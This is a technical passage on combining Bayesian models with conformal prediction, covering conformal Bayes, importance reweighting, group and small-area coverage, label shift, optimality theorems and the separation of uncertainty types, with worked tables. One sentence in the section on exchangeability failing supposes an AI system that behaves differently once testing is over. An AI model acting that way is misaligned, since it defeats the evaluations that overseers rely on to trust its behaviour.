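Predicting for a new group requires the groups themselves to be exchangeable. In the earlier example with measuring instruments, an interval based on many readings from one instrument covered only 66% of readings from another. Even a million readings from one instrument would not guarantee 90% coverage for another. With one reading from each of nine exchangeable instruments, and a score function fixed in advance, a reading from a tenth is exchangeable with the other nine. Nine calibration cases are the minimum for a finite set with guaranteed 90% coverage.

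Time series can have a similar symmetry. Suppose the probability of a weather record depends only on the first day's weather and the number of transitions of each type, such as rain to rain or rain to dry. If the weather also keeps returning to its starting state, the distribution of the record is a mixture of Markov chains, in each of which the chance of rain depends only on the previous day's weather. A forecaster using this model would learn separate rates of rain for days after rain and days after dry weather, unlike the forecaster who announced 50% every day.

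### What happens when exchangeability fails

An abrupt change affects both methods in much the same way. Suppose the outcomes are normal with standard deviation 1, both analysts have ample data, and the mean jumps by 2 just before the new case. Both 90% intervals extend 1.645 either side of the old mean, so both now cover 36% of outcomes. More data from before the change would not raise that coverage.

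For a fixed threshold, such a change can lower coverage by at most the total variation distance $d$, which is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. The bound holds because "the set contains the outcome" is itself an event. When group B grew from a tenth to half of the cases, $d$ was 0.4, so conformal coverage was guaranteed to be at least 50%. It was actually 71%. Bayesian intervals can also lose at most $d$ from whatever coverage they had before the change.

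An analyst can model gradual change. Suppose the mean rises by 0.02 per case over 100 cases, with noise of standard deviation 1. If the analyst ignores the order of the cases, a normal model or a conformal set gives an interval of about $\pm1.90$ around the overall average. This interval covers 81% of outcomes for the next case but only 14% for a case 100 steps later.

A Bayesian can replace the exchangeable model with a straight-line trend. The conformal analyst can fit the same line and use its errors as scores, because the rank argument needs only exchangeable scores. If the trend is straight, both approaches return to about 90% coverage for the next case. The Bayesian interval widens further ahead because the slope is uncertain, and it keeps its 90% coverage 100 steps later. The conformal interval has a constant width, so it loses coverage as the fitted line becomes less accurate outside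 the range of the data. If the analyst fits the line to the 100 cases and calibrates it on many others from the same period, coverage 100 steps later is about 86%. If the trend levels off, both intervals will be centred in the wrong place.

Counting misses can help an analyst tell a wrong model from a change in the data source. Bayesian intervals can miss too often for either reason. But if a conformal predictor misses too often while adding each outcome to its data as it goes, that is evidence that the source has changed, whatever the quality of the model. This check needs outcomes from after the change, which the analyst will not have in time if, for example, an AI system starts to behave differently once testing is over.

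## Using the posterior predictive density as a conformal score

When the cases are exchangeable, an analyst can keep a Bayesian model and still have the conformal guarantee by using the model only to score outcomes. The natural score is the negative posterior predictive density, so a larger score means a worse fit. Fong and Holmes call this combination conformal Bayes. *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (2026) uses two terms from Vovk and colleagues to describe how the model's role changes. Conformal Bayes turns the Bayesian model from a "hard model", on whose truth the stated probabilities depend, into a "soft model", which affects only how informative the sets are.

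### The algorithm

For a new input $x_{n+1}$, conformal Bayes takes each candidate outcome $y$ in turn:

1. Add the case $(x_{n+1},y)$ to the $n$ observed cases.
2. Compute the posterior from all $n+1$ cases.
3. Compute the posterior predictive density of every case's outcome under that posterior.
4. Keep $y$ if more than a share $\alpha$ of the $n+1$ densities are no higher than the candidate's own density, which counts as one of them.

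This is full conformal prediction with a particular score, so the score must be symmetric. It is, because the posterior in the second step is

$$p(\theta\mid \text{all } n+1 \text{ cases})\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n+1}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta),$$

and a product is the same in any order. Swapping two cases therefore swaps their scores and leaves the other scores alone. The rank argument then gives the usual marginal coverage, whether or not the model is right.

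For Czuber's counts, the normal model with its variance fixed at 1 gave a 90% credible interval of 15 to 18, which had a 41% chance of containing a new count. Using the same model's predictive density as a conformal score gives the set 11 to 22, which has an 89% chance. Changing the variance to 14 gives the same set. In a normal model with equal noise, the density falls with distance from the posterior mean at the same rate for every case, so the assumed variance has almost no effect on how the cases are ranked.

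Deliu and Liseo reproduce a formula from Bersson and Hoff for the ends of the set under this model. Each observed count has a mirror value, which is the candidate that would lie equally far from the posterior mean on the other side. The ends of the 90% set are the second-smallest and second-largest of the 38 values made up of the 19 counts and their mirror values. With a variance of 14, the ends are 10.4 and 22.

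### Reweighting instead of refitting

Most Bayesian models have no such formula. Analysts usually represent the posterior with several thousand parameter values drawn by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of slow sampling algorithms. Conformal Bayes seems to need a new MCMC run for every candidate. Earlier studies, including the 2001 comparison by Melluish and colleagues, avoided this problem by using models with simple posteriors.

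Fong and Holmes's solution, add-one-in importance sampling, needs only one run. Adding a candidate multiplies the old posterior by a single factor, the candidate's likelihood:

$$p(\theta\mid \text{data},y)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x_{n+1},\theta)\;p(\theta\mid\text{data}).$$

So the analyst can keep the old draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ and give more weight to those that make the candidate likely. The estimated density for case $i$ is

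$$\hat p_i=\sum_{t=1}^T w_t\,p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{p(y\mid x_{n+1},\theta_t)}{\sum_{s}p(y\mid x_{n+1},\theta_s)}.$$

Suppose two of the draws for Czuber's urn are $\theta=16$ and $\theta=17$, and the candidate is 22. With a variance of 14, the likelihood at 17 is about one and a half times the likelihood at 16, so the draw at 17 gets about 60% of their combined weight and the draw at 16 gets about 40%.

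The amount of computation for each new input is proportional to the product of the numbers of candidates, draws and cases. One of Fong and Holmes's experiments used 100 candidates, 8,000 draws and about 310 patients, which meant roughly 250 million multiplications for each new patient. A graphics processor computed the sets for all 133 test patients in 0.7 seconds. The original MCMC run took 22 seconds, and repeating it for every candidate and every test patient would have taken more than three days.

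Reweighting works badly when a few draws get most of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_t w_t^2$, which equals $T$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. For Czuber's urn and the candidate 22, it is about 91% of $T$ when the variance is 14, but only 26% when the variance is 1. Under the wrong model, 22 is almost impossible, so the draws with the highest $\theta$ get most of the weight. Fong and Holmes saw the same pattern in their experiments, though the effective sample size stayed large enough for a reliable estimate.

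They expect serious problems when a single candidate can shift the posterior a long way, and advise checking the weights in models with very many parameters. Adding a case is still safer than removing one, because a new case usually narrows the posterior, so the old draws already cover the region where the new posterior is concentrated. Leave-one-out methods remove a case by dividing by its likelihood, which can produce enormous weights.

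Even with stable weights, the guarantee is no longer exact. The observed cases affect the score through the draws, while the candidate affects it only through the weights, so a score computed from finitely many draws is not quite symmetric. *Approximating full conformal prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber, 2026) proposes a correction that compares the candidate with one observed case at a time. For each comparison, the draws come from a posterior that excludes both cases, and the weights then add both in the same way. The candidate stays in the set if it fits worse in fewer than $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of these comparisons.

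The correction guarantees coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$ for any number of draws, and close to $1-\alpha$ if the scores are stable and the analyst widens the set slightly. Without the stability assumption, the guarantee at an 80% target is only 60%. The method also needs a posterior that leaves out each observed case in turn, which removes much of the saving in computation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect coverage near the target in practice, so the guarantee mainly protects against the worst case.

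### Regression with a bad prior

Fong and Holmes tested conformal Bayes at a target coverage of 80%. Their main data set records how far diabetes had progressed in 442 patients, with ten measurements for each. They fitted a linear regression with normal noise, using two priors for the noise level, a reasonable one and one heavily concentrated near zero. They averaged each result over 50 random splits of the patients into training and test sets.

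| Prior for the noise | Bayes: coverage | Bayes: length | Conformal Bayes: coverage | Conformal Bayes: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 80.6% | 1.84 | 80.8% | 1.87 |
| Too small | 56.3% | 1.14 | 80.9% | 1.87 |

The 56.3% coverage is about what we would expect from the lengths, since if an interval of length 1.84 covers 80% of normally distributed errors, one of length 1.14 covers 57%. Conformal Bayes corrects the length completely because it uses only the ranks of the densities, which a wrong noise level barely affects. The model assumes the same noise for every patient, so a wrong noise level changes all the densities in nearly the same way, as it did with Czuber's counts.

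Conformal prediction has a harder time correcting for a prior that makes the predictions worse. When Fong and Holmes used a prior that pulled the regression coefficients almost to zero, conformal Bayes still had 80.9% coverage, but its intervals were 2.60 long, 40% longer than with a sensible prior. The ordinary Bayesian intervals had only slightly lower coverage, 77.9%, with a length of 2.56, because the model's noise estimate grew to account for the poor predictions. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) notes that conformal sets can become arbitrarily large when the prior conflicts strongly with the data.

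Conformal Bayes can also shorten intervals. The errors in the Boston house price data have heavy tails, and even with the reasonable prior, the Bayesian intervals had 86.0% coverage and a length of 1.35. The conformal Bayes intervals had 80.0% coverage and a length of 1.12.

Non-Bayesian methods did about as well. On the diabetes data, full conformal prediction with the lasso, a regression that sets some coefficients to zero, gave intervals of length 1.86. But Fong and Holmes chose the strength of the lasso's penalty in advance, using data that did not include the candidate, which breaks the symmetry that full conformal prediction needs. Choosing it again for every candidate would have taken 17 minutes. In a Bayesian model, the penalty strength is another parameter with a prior, so reweighting the draws updates it too.

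### Groups with different amounts of noise

When cases are exchangeable only within groups, Fong and Holmes compute the densities from a hierarchical model of all the groups and rank the candidate only against cases from its own group.

They simulated five groups with ten training cases each. The model allowed each group its own regression line but assumed one noise level for all five. In the misspecified version of the simulation, the noise differed a great deal between groups:

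| Group | True noise (standard deviation) | Bayes: coverage | Bayes: length | Conformal Bayes: coverage | Conformal Bayes: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 83% | 3.65 | 79% | 4.01 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 52% | 3.61 | 81% | 7.27 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 97% | 3.59 | 82% | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 100% | 3.57 | 84% | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 83% | 3.61 | 80% | 3.47 |
| Overall | | 83% | 3.61 | 81% | 3.65 |

The Bayesian intervals' overall coverage looks adequate at 83%, but they miss almost half the outcomes in group 2. Conformal Bayes gives sets with nearly the same average length, but they are longer where there is more noise. With ten cases in each group, the rank rule should give 9/11, or 82%, coverage in every group, and the observed coverage in each group is within simulation error of that.

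When all five groups had the same noise level, both methods had close to 80% coverage, but the conformal intervals were 13% wider (3.13 against 2.77). The Bayesian model estimated one noise level from all 50 cases, while the conformal method set each group's width from its ten cases.

The even coverage comes mostly from ranking within groups, because the density score alone does not produce it, even when the model is correct. In the earlier example, 90% of cases had noise with a standard deviation of 1 (group A) and 10% had noise with a standard deviation of 3 (group B). Suppose a Bayesian model has both values right, so that its 90% credible intervals cover 90% in each group. If we now rank the densities of all cases together, the conformal intervals are $\pm1.78$ in A and $\pm2.96$ in B, and their coverage is 92% in A but 68% in B. Outcomes in B have lower densities because they are more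 spread out, so a single density cutoff excludes more of them. Conformal Bayes applied this way shortens the intervals by 4% on average, from 3.95 to 3.80, but they cover too few outcomes in the noisier group.

Ranking within groups is impractical when the groups are tiny. Fong and Holmes also analysed radon levels in 919 Minnesota homes across 85 counties, about half of which had four measurements or fewer. With four measurements, any conformal set at a level above 80% is the whole number line. In one county with a single measurement, the conformal set for first-floor readings was the whole line at levels above 50% and empty at lower levels. The hierarchical Bayesian model gives a usable interval for every county, but its accuracy in the smallest counties depends on how similar they are to the others.

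### Correcting coverage with empty sets

On two classification problems, Fong and Holmes found that Bayesian sets contained the true outcome more often than the target rate, which was again 80%. They used logistic regression to predict whether a breast tumour was malignant (569 tumours, with 30 measurements each) and whether a speaker had Parkinson's disease (195 voice recordings).

| | Breast cancer: Bayes | Breast cancer: conformal Bayes | Parkinson's: Bayes | Parkinson's: conformal Bayes |
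|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99.0% | 81.2% | 95.5% | 81.5% |
| Average set size | 1.06 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.93 |
| Sets with both labels | 5.9% | 0% | 31.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty sets | 0% | 18.6% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Errors among single labels | 1.1% | 0.2% | 6.4% | 12.4% |

An average set size of 0.81 is possible only because many sets are empty. The breast cancer model classifies nearly every tumour correctly, so a procedure that aims for 80% coverage has to exclude the right label from about one set in five, which it does by excluding both labels. The remaining sets each contain one label, which is almost always right, and coverage falls to 81% because 18.6% of patients get an empty set.

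It is hard to call this an improvement, because a doctor gains nothing from an empty set and the Bayesian model's 99% coverage is not a sign of poor calibration. A credible set must contain at least 80% of the predictive probability, so when one label has a probability of 98%, the smallest such set also has a probability of 98%. To check the model's calibration, we would have to compare the 99% coverage with the average probability that the model gave to its sets, not with the 80% target.

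The empty sets could serve as warnings because they withhold labels from difficult tumours, which is why errors among single labels drop from 1.1% to 0.2%. But the model's probabilities already identify uncertain cases, so an analyst can use them directly to decide when to withhold a label. Fong and Holmes suggest reporting the Bayesian probability whenever the conformal set is empty. For a classifier this accurate, raising the target coverage to 99% would also make sense.

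The Parkinson's data show a more ordinary trade-off. The Bayesian sets contain both labels for 31% of recordings, which is safe but uninformative. Conformal Bayes gives a single label for almost 93%, and 12.4% of those labels are wrong, about twice the Bayesian rate. Which method is better depends on how bad a wrong diagnosis is compared with having to run another test, and the 80% target does not account for either.

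### The split version

Deliu and Liseo describe a Bayesian form of split conformal prediction, in which the score comes from a posterior fitted once, to the training cases. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) distinguishes this fixed score from Fong and Holmes's, in which each candidate value changes the posterior and every case's score. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* combines the two ideas by applying add-one-in weights to draws from a posterior fitted only to the training cases.

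Freezing the posterior also removes the problem with finitely many draws. The draws are part of a score function fixed before anyone looks at the calibration cases, so the guarantee remains exact even if the draws approximate the posterior poorly.

Deliu and Liseo simulated 20 counts, each the number of successes in 20 trials with a success rate of 70%, and aimed for 90% coverage. All the conformal methods reached the target over 1,000 repetitions, but the split versions were, as usual, more variable and slightly less efficient than the full ones. Ordinary credible intervals did just as well with a neutral prior, and conformal prediction helped only when strong priors made the credible intervals lose coverage.

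Deliu and Liseo consider other scores. One moves both ends of the credible interval at each input outward or inward by the same amount, which the calibration cases determine. If the model for groups A and B were correct, this amount would be close to zero, so the intervals would keep their 90% coverage in both groups. In the simulated counts, this score tended to give wider sets than the others.

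### Averaging over several models

When an analyst has several plausible models, using the same data to choose one for the score may break the symmetry. *CBMA* (Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong, 2025) instead averages the models' predictive densities, weighting each model by its posterior probability after the candidate joins the data. The average is the predictive density of one larger Bayesian model in which the choice of model is another unknown parameter, so the score is symmetric and the usual guarantee applies without splitting the data. The weights also take little compute to update, since each is the model's old probability multiplied by the density it gave the candidate, then rescaled.

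In one simulation, the noise increased with the input, but all 11 regressions, which were of increasing complexity, assumed constant noise. With an 80% coverage target and 100 observations (60 of them for training), the averaged conformal intervals had a mean length of 2.634 and covered 79.2% of outcomes. Conformal intervals from the single models had lengths of 2.67 to 2.71. Intervals from ordinary Bayesian model averaging had a length of 3.122 and covered 83.1% of outcomes.

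Averaging gains only about 1% over the best single model, much less than the standard errors of the two lengths (around 0.09). It matters more when it is possible to choose a bad model. With a stronger relationship between input and outcome, the simplest model had a conformal length of 3.99, compared with 2.68 for the average. In theory, if one of the models is true, its weight approaches one and the sets become as small as that model's own conformal sets. If all of the models are wrong, the weight goes to the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, which need not be the one with the shortest intervals.

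### Letting the score guide the sampling

For large models, the MCMC run takes far more computation than the conformal step. In *SCOPE Before You Sample*, Moslemi, Liang and Shahbaba (2026) use the conformal score to decide where to focus that computation. Some parameters affect the edge of the prediction set much more than others, and a parameter that the data leave very uncertain may hardly affect it.

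SCOPE uses held-out "guide" cases whose scores are close to the threshold, since a small change could move these into or out of the set. It finds the directions in parameter space that change their scores most and runs MCMC only along those directions. For the uncertainty in all other directions, it uses a normal approximation that takes little compute.

On six standard regression data sets, SCOPE took a median of 89 seconds, compared with 1,171 seconds for a full MCMC method with a fixed computing budget. Across those six data sets and two simulations, the median difference in log loss on test data was 0.002, though on one data set SCOPE was worse by 0.266. At a 90% target, its coverage ranged from 89.7% to 91.8%.

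These coverage figures come from the default version, which uses the same guide cases to choose the directions and set the threshold. The rank argument does not hold when cases are reused this way, so Moslemi and colleagues prove only that coverage is at least 90% in the limit of many guide cases. Their finite-sample bound can be uninformative at the sizes they tested. A second version sets the threshold with fresh calibration cases and has the ordinary guarantee. Its coverage was almost the same, at 89.3% to 91.1%, so there is little reason to give up the guarantee unless labelled data are very scarce.

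### Conformal Bayes under label shift

Conformal Bayes needs the same corrections as other conformal methods when the new cases come from a different population. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) studies label shift in which high outcomes become more common, as when chemists train a model on one selection of compounds and apply it to another. The simulations reweight each outcome $y$ in proportion to $e^{\beta y}$, with $\beta$ known.

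With 2,000 training cases and five features, ordinary conformal Bayes with a 90% target covered only 83.9% of outcomes under the largest shift, $\beta=0.6$. Weighting the calibration scores by $e^{\beta y}$ restored 90% coverage for all three scores Choi used. The first was the original predictive density, the second multiplied that density by $e^{\beta y}$ and rescaled it, and the third adjusted the posterior for the parameters instead. The choice of score affected only the width of the intervals.

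Adjusting the predictive density gave the narrowest intervals in this first experiment. But with 50 features and only 50 training cases, it gave by far the widest. Their mean width was 11.5, and adjusting the posterior instead reduced it by 43%, to 6.6. The adjustment to the predictive density moves each prediction by $\beta$ times its predictive variance, which was large here because the parameters were so uncertain. The unadjusted density did nearly as well as the adjusted posterior, so the 43% reduction is due more to the harm of adjusting an uncertain predictive distribution than to the benefit of adjusting the posterior.

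Choi's threshold also leaves out the weight of the new case, so its coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of a large calibration set. In practice, an analyst would also have to estimate $\beta$.

### The set is no longer a probability statement

The 90% level of a conformal Bayes set is a coverage rate, not the probability that the set contains this outcome given these data, even though the set is computed from a posterior distribution. For Czuber's counts, the models with variances of 14 and 1 lead to the same conformal set, 11 to 22, but its predictive probability is 88% under the first model and practically 100% under the second.

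The analyst can still use the posterior predictive distribution to calculate other probabilities, but the conformal guarantee does not apply to them. For example, the variance-1 model gives a chance of about one in 19,000 that the next count exceeds 20, when the true chance is about 15%. Conformal Bayes corrects the coverage of the model's 90% set but does not change the model's estimate of this probability.

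## How the quality of the Bayesian model affects set size

Conformal calibration determines the marginal coverage of a conformal Bayes set, so the quality of the working model can affect only how large the sets are and where they are wide. Errors in the model affect these only if they change the ranking of outcomes, in which case they can make the sets much larger. The wrong variance for Czuber's counts, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged and so has no effect on the sets. Accurate prior information can make the sets smaller.

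### Why a density cutoff gives the smallest sets

If we know the density of the next outcome, the shortest set with 90% probability contains all outcomes above some density cutoff. Suppose a set with 90% probability includes a stretch where the density is 0.1 and leaves out a stretch where it is 0.2. We can remove one unit of length from the first stretch and add half a unit from the second, which keeps the probability the same and makes the set half a unit shorter. We can keep making such swaps until every included outcome has at least as high a density as every excluded one.

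In practice we don't know the density, and we want the set to keep its coverage whatever the data source is. Hoff (2021), in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2023, proves that the posterior predictive density is then the best score. The theorem judges a procedure $C$ by its expected size, averaged over a prior $\pi$ on data sources $P$:

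$$\int E_P\big[\text{size of }C(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)\big]\,d\pi(P).$$

Among all procedures that have the same coverage as conformal Bayes under every source, conformal Bayes has the smallest average size.

The theorem assumes independent draws from a single source and no inputs. The source can be any distribution with a density, or any distribution on a countable list of outcomes. The prior must also give positive probability density to every data set that could occur. Even a prior that considers only normal distributions meets this mild condition, because a normal density is never zero.

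The proof turns the problem into a choice about each possible collection of $n+1$ values. Given the collection but not the order, each value is equally likely to be the new one. A procedure with exactly 90% coverage under every source must therefore accept 90% of the possible choices of new value, for practically every collection. Accepting $y_i$ adds to the size of the set only when the other $n$ values turn up as the data, so its cost is proportional to their density under the model and prior, $m(\text{others})$. Since

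$$m(\text{all } n+1)=m(\text{others})\;p(y_i\mid\text{others})$$

and the left-hand side is the same for every $i$, the cheapest values to accept are those with the highest posterior predictive density.

Deliu and Liseo describe conformal Bayes as optimal among all methods with the same or higher coverage. Hoff proves a weaker result for this setting. Among methods with higher coverage, the result applies only to conformal procedures whose coverage is the same under every source. It remains open whether another procedure with coverage of at least 90% everywhere could have a smaller average set size.

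Hoff's score also computes each value's density from a posterior that excludes that value, whereas Fong and Holmes's score uses a posterior that includes it. Bersson and Hoff (2022) prove in *Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas* that both scores give the same set under a normal model. Deliu and Liseo point out that the two scores are not equivalent under a binomial model.

### What a good prior saves

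An earlier example had one observation with noise variance 1 and a standard normal prior for the mean. For this case Hoff derives an interval that assumes normal noise instead of using ranks. It has exactly 90% coverage at every true mean, and the smallest average width under the prior among intervals with that property. The table compares its expected width with those of the credible interval and the standard flat-prior interval.

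| Interval | Width, averaged over the prior | Width if the true mean is 0 | Width if the true mean is 3 | Coverage at 0 and at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 93% and 68% |
| Flat prior | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 90% and 90% |
| Hoff | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 90% and 90% |

If the prior is right, Hoff's interval is about 9% narrower than the flat-prior interval on average. If the true mean is 3, Hoff's interval is about 15% wider, while the credible interval stays the same width but loses coverage.

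The reduction in size can be larger when the outcome has several dimensions. With two-dimensional outcomes, Hoff found that the region had close to half the area of the standard one when the observation agreed with the prior. In a regression with 100 observations and 75 coefficients, an accurate prior concentrated near zero made the intervals about 10% narrower. When Hoff made the prior variance four times too small, the intervals were still narrower than the standard ones if the coefficients were small, but could be wider if they were large.

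### The price of calibration when the model is right

*Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression* (Burnaev and Vovk, 2014) examines what an analyst loses by adding conformal calibration to a Bayesian model that is already correct. The model is a linear regression with a fixed number of inputs and normal noise of known standard deviation $\sigma$. The Bayesian interval is then the shortest one with the right coverage given the training data and the new input. The conformal version excludes a candidate response if its residual is among the largest or smallest.

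As $n$ grows, the two intervals converge. The difference between their upper ends is approximately normal with mean zero and variance

$$\frac1n\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{f(z_p)^2}-c\,\sigma^2\right],$$

and the same holds for the lower ends. For a 90% interval, $p$ is 0.95 and $f(z_p)$ is the density of the noise at its 95th percentile. The constant $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the inputs.

With 1,000 cases, the formula gives a standard deviation of about $0.06\sigma$ for each end of a 90% interval that is $3.29\sigma$ wide. For a 99% interval, which is $5.15\sigma$ wide, the standard deviation is about $0.15\sigma$. The conformal ends vary more at high levels because they depend on the few residuals in the tails, while the Bayesian interval takes the shape of the tails from the normal model.

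Because the differences average zero, conformal intervals are not systematically wider in large samples. Calibration adds some random variation to their ends, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The prior makes no difference in this limit, and the result also holds for ordinary least squares. The formula is only a rough guide for small samples, where the prior can matter a good deal.

### The price of a wrong model

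*Hedging predictions in machine learning* compares the two methods on ridge regression with a wrong model. It concludes that the conformal predictions at worst become "useless (but at least harmless)", whereas the Bayesian ones can become misleading.

A wrong model can also do harm by making the intervals too narrow in some places and too wide in others. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a parabola, a correct model would give 90% intervals of $\pm0.49$ everywhere. With the straight line and the absolute-error score, the conformal intervals are about $\pm0.69$, or 40% wider, but they cover only a little over half of the outcomes at the edges of the data. A user who saw only the wide intervals and the correct overall coverage might wrongly conclude that the intervals were wide enough at the edges too.

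### Small areas, where prior information pays

Prior information is most valuable when each group has few observations but there are many similar groups. Statisticians call work in this setting small-area estimation, where an "area" can be a county or a social group. An interval based only on one area's data can have the right coverage but be too wide to use. A Bayesian interval that also uses data from other areas is narrower, but its coverage depends on how typical the area is.

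To illustrate the problem, Bersson and Hoff use three observations per area, noise with variance 1 and a coverage target of 75%. The area means follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2. The Bayesian interval's coverage averages 75% over areas, but their formula gives 77% in an area whose mean is 0 and only 64% in an area whose mean is 2.

Like Fong and Holmes with groups, they use data from the other areas only in the score and rank the candidate against the area's own observations. The set then keeps its coverage in every area, and has the smallest expected size if the working model is right. A prior that comes from independent data on other areas cannot affect the coverage.

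Suppose a county's three readings are 4, 5 and 9. The highest level at which three readings can give a finite set is 75%. The table shows the set under Bersson and Hoff's normal model for three priors. Each informative prior carries as much weight as six readings.

| Prior from other counties | 75% set | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| Mean of 6 | 2.25 to 9 | 6.75 |
| Mean of 20 | 4 to 29.5 | 25.5 |

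A prior that agrees with the readings shortens the set by a third. A prior centred on 20 makes it two and a half times as wide because, under the model, values between the readings and 20 are more plausible than the readings themselves. All three procedures have the same coverage guarantee, so the choice between them depends on how similar the counties really are.

### Limiting the damage from a bad prior

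An analyst who doubts the prior can replace it with one that loses influence when it conflicts with the data. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use such a prior for the errors of an already trained prediction model. They assume that the model was trained on one population and is now used on another, from which a few calibration cases are available. The calibration and new cases are exchangeable, so full conformal prediction on the errors keeps its marginal coverage.

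The usual score, the absolute error, works well if the errors centre on zero. If the model predicts consistently too low in the new population, all the errors are large and the intervals become wide. Subtracting the average error first removes this bias, but with few cases the average is noisy. The new score subtracts only a share $a$ of the average error $\bar r$. In the simpler of two versions, the share is

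$$a=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n\,\bar r^2}\right),$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors. With ten cases and a variance of 1, an average error of 0.3 gives no correction, 0.5 gives a 60% correction, and 2 gives 97.5%. The fuller version uses a heavy-tailed prior centred on zero. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove that, as the average error grows, its score comes to rank outcomes as if the analyst had subtracted the whole average.

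One test used a model trained to estimate age from photographs of people aged 18 to 50. The model was then calibrated and tested either on the same age range or on people over 50. The table shows the average width of 90% intervals over 300 trials, with ten calibration cases.

| Score | Ages 18 to 50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 3.39 | 7.86 |
| Ordinary normal prior | 3.45 | 5.02 |
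| Average error subtracted | 3.63 | 2.92 |
| Heavy-tailed prior | 3.44 | 2.86 |

The ordinary normal prior had as much weight as the data, so it removed only half of the bias. The heavy-tailed prior did well in both populations, but most of the benefit came from subtracting the average error, which can be done without a Bayesian model. On the original age range, this simpler method gave sets only about 6% wider than those from the heavy-tailed prior, and with 50 calibration cases the difference practically disappeared. Neither method can correct a model whose errors are positive for some inputs and negative for others, such as the line fitted to a parabola.

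### Sets that follow separate peaks

A good working model can also reduce the width of a prediction set by identifying unlikely outcomes that lie between likely ones. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* tests this with outcomes drawn with equal probability from two normal distributions, whose means are 4 apart and whose standard deviations are both 0.4. The working model is a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to 200 training cases, and the score is the negative logarithm of its posterior predictive density.

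The method chooses the threshold to minimise expected set size subject to a calibration-conditional guarantee. It aims for coverage of at least 80% for at least 80% of calibration sets, and enforces this with Snell and Griffiths's Dirichlet bound. Each trial used 100 calibration cases.

| Method | Average size | Average coverage | Trials with at least 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, absolute error | 4.82 | 76.0% | 32% |
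| Split conformal, estimated quantiles | 4.67 | 80.0% | 44% |
| Density score, Snell and Griffiths's threshold | 2.06 | 82.1% | 78% |
| Density score, optimised threshold | 2.07 | 82.6% | 80% |

The reduction from 4.82 to 2.07 comes from the shape of the sets, as the paper acknowledges. The shortest single interval with 80% coverage is 4.67 long because it must span the gap between the peaks, while two separate intervals need a total length of only 2.05. Raising the density cutoff always shrinks the set, so the best cutoff is the highest one that meets the guarantee. Snell and Griffiths's rule already selects that cutoff, so optimising the threshold adds almost nothing.

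The reported sizes are probably a little too low, because any set that covers 82.6% of these outcomes must have a length of at least 2.17. The 76.0% for split conformal prediction is also lower than it should be with exchangeable data. The two split methods guarantee only marginal coverage, so their low shares in the last column do not by themselves show that the methods failed.

The choice of score also affected set size on real images. In a test on difficult photographs from 200 classes, with an 80% coverage target, ordinary split conformal sets contained 123 labels on average. The average was 40 with a score that averaged 30 randomised versions of the classifier and gave more weight to versions that assigned the candidate label a higher probability. An additional experiment indicated that the difference came from the score, not the stricter guarantee.

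In the two-peak experiment, the working model had the right form. If the analyst had used a single normal distribution instead, its density would have been highest in the gap between the peaks, where almost no outcomes fall. Every conformal set would then have been one interval, at least 4.67 long for 80% coverage.

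## Separating lack of knowledge from irreducible noise

Whether more data would narrow a wide prediction interval depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise and remains however much data is collected. A Bayesian model divides its predictive uncertainty into these two parts, but an ordinary conformal set does not. If the Bayesian model is wrong, the division can be wrong too, because error caused by the model can be counted as noise or left out altogether.

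### The Bayesian split

For a numerical outcome, the split follows from the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y^*\mid x,\text{data})=E_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y^*\mid x,\theta)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(E[y^*\mid x,\theta]\big).$$

The first term is the noise variance, averaged over the posterior. The second is the variance of the predicted mean across the posterior, which measures how much that mean differs between plausible parameter values. For Czuber's counts, the two terms were 14 and 0.72.

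Suppose a laboratory has measured the strength of a common alloy 99 times and of a new alloy once. Measurements scatter around each alloy's true strength with a known standard deviation of 1. A Bayesian analyst uses a separate flat prior for each true strength. A conformal analyst uses each alloy's average in the same 100 measurements as the prediction for that alloy, and the absolute error as the score. The conformal analyst then calibrates on many further measurements, 1% of which are of the new alloy.

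| | Common alloy | New alloy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the predicted mean | 0.01 | 1 |
| Bayesian 90% interval | ±1.65 | ±2.33 |
| Split conformal 90% interval | ±1.66 | ±1.66 |
| Coverage, Bayesian | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage, split conformal | 90% | 76% |

The conformal intervals have the same width because the score measures only total error, and nearly all the calibration errors come from the common alloy. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes how noise and model error jointly determine the single threshold that sets this width. *Conformal Prediction* (Bianchi) notes that the method never averages over the models that other samples might have produced.

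The coverages for the new alloy are averages over the possible values of its one measurement. If that measurement were two units too high, coverage would be 37% for the conformal interval and 63% for the Bayesian one.

Setting a separate conformal threshold for the new alloy would require at least nine calibration measurements of that alloy. Adding those nine measurements to the training data instead would reduce the variance of the alloy's predicted mean from 1 to 0.1.

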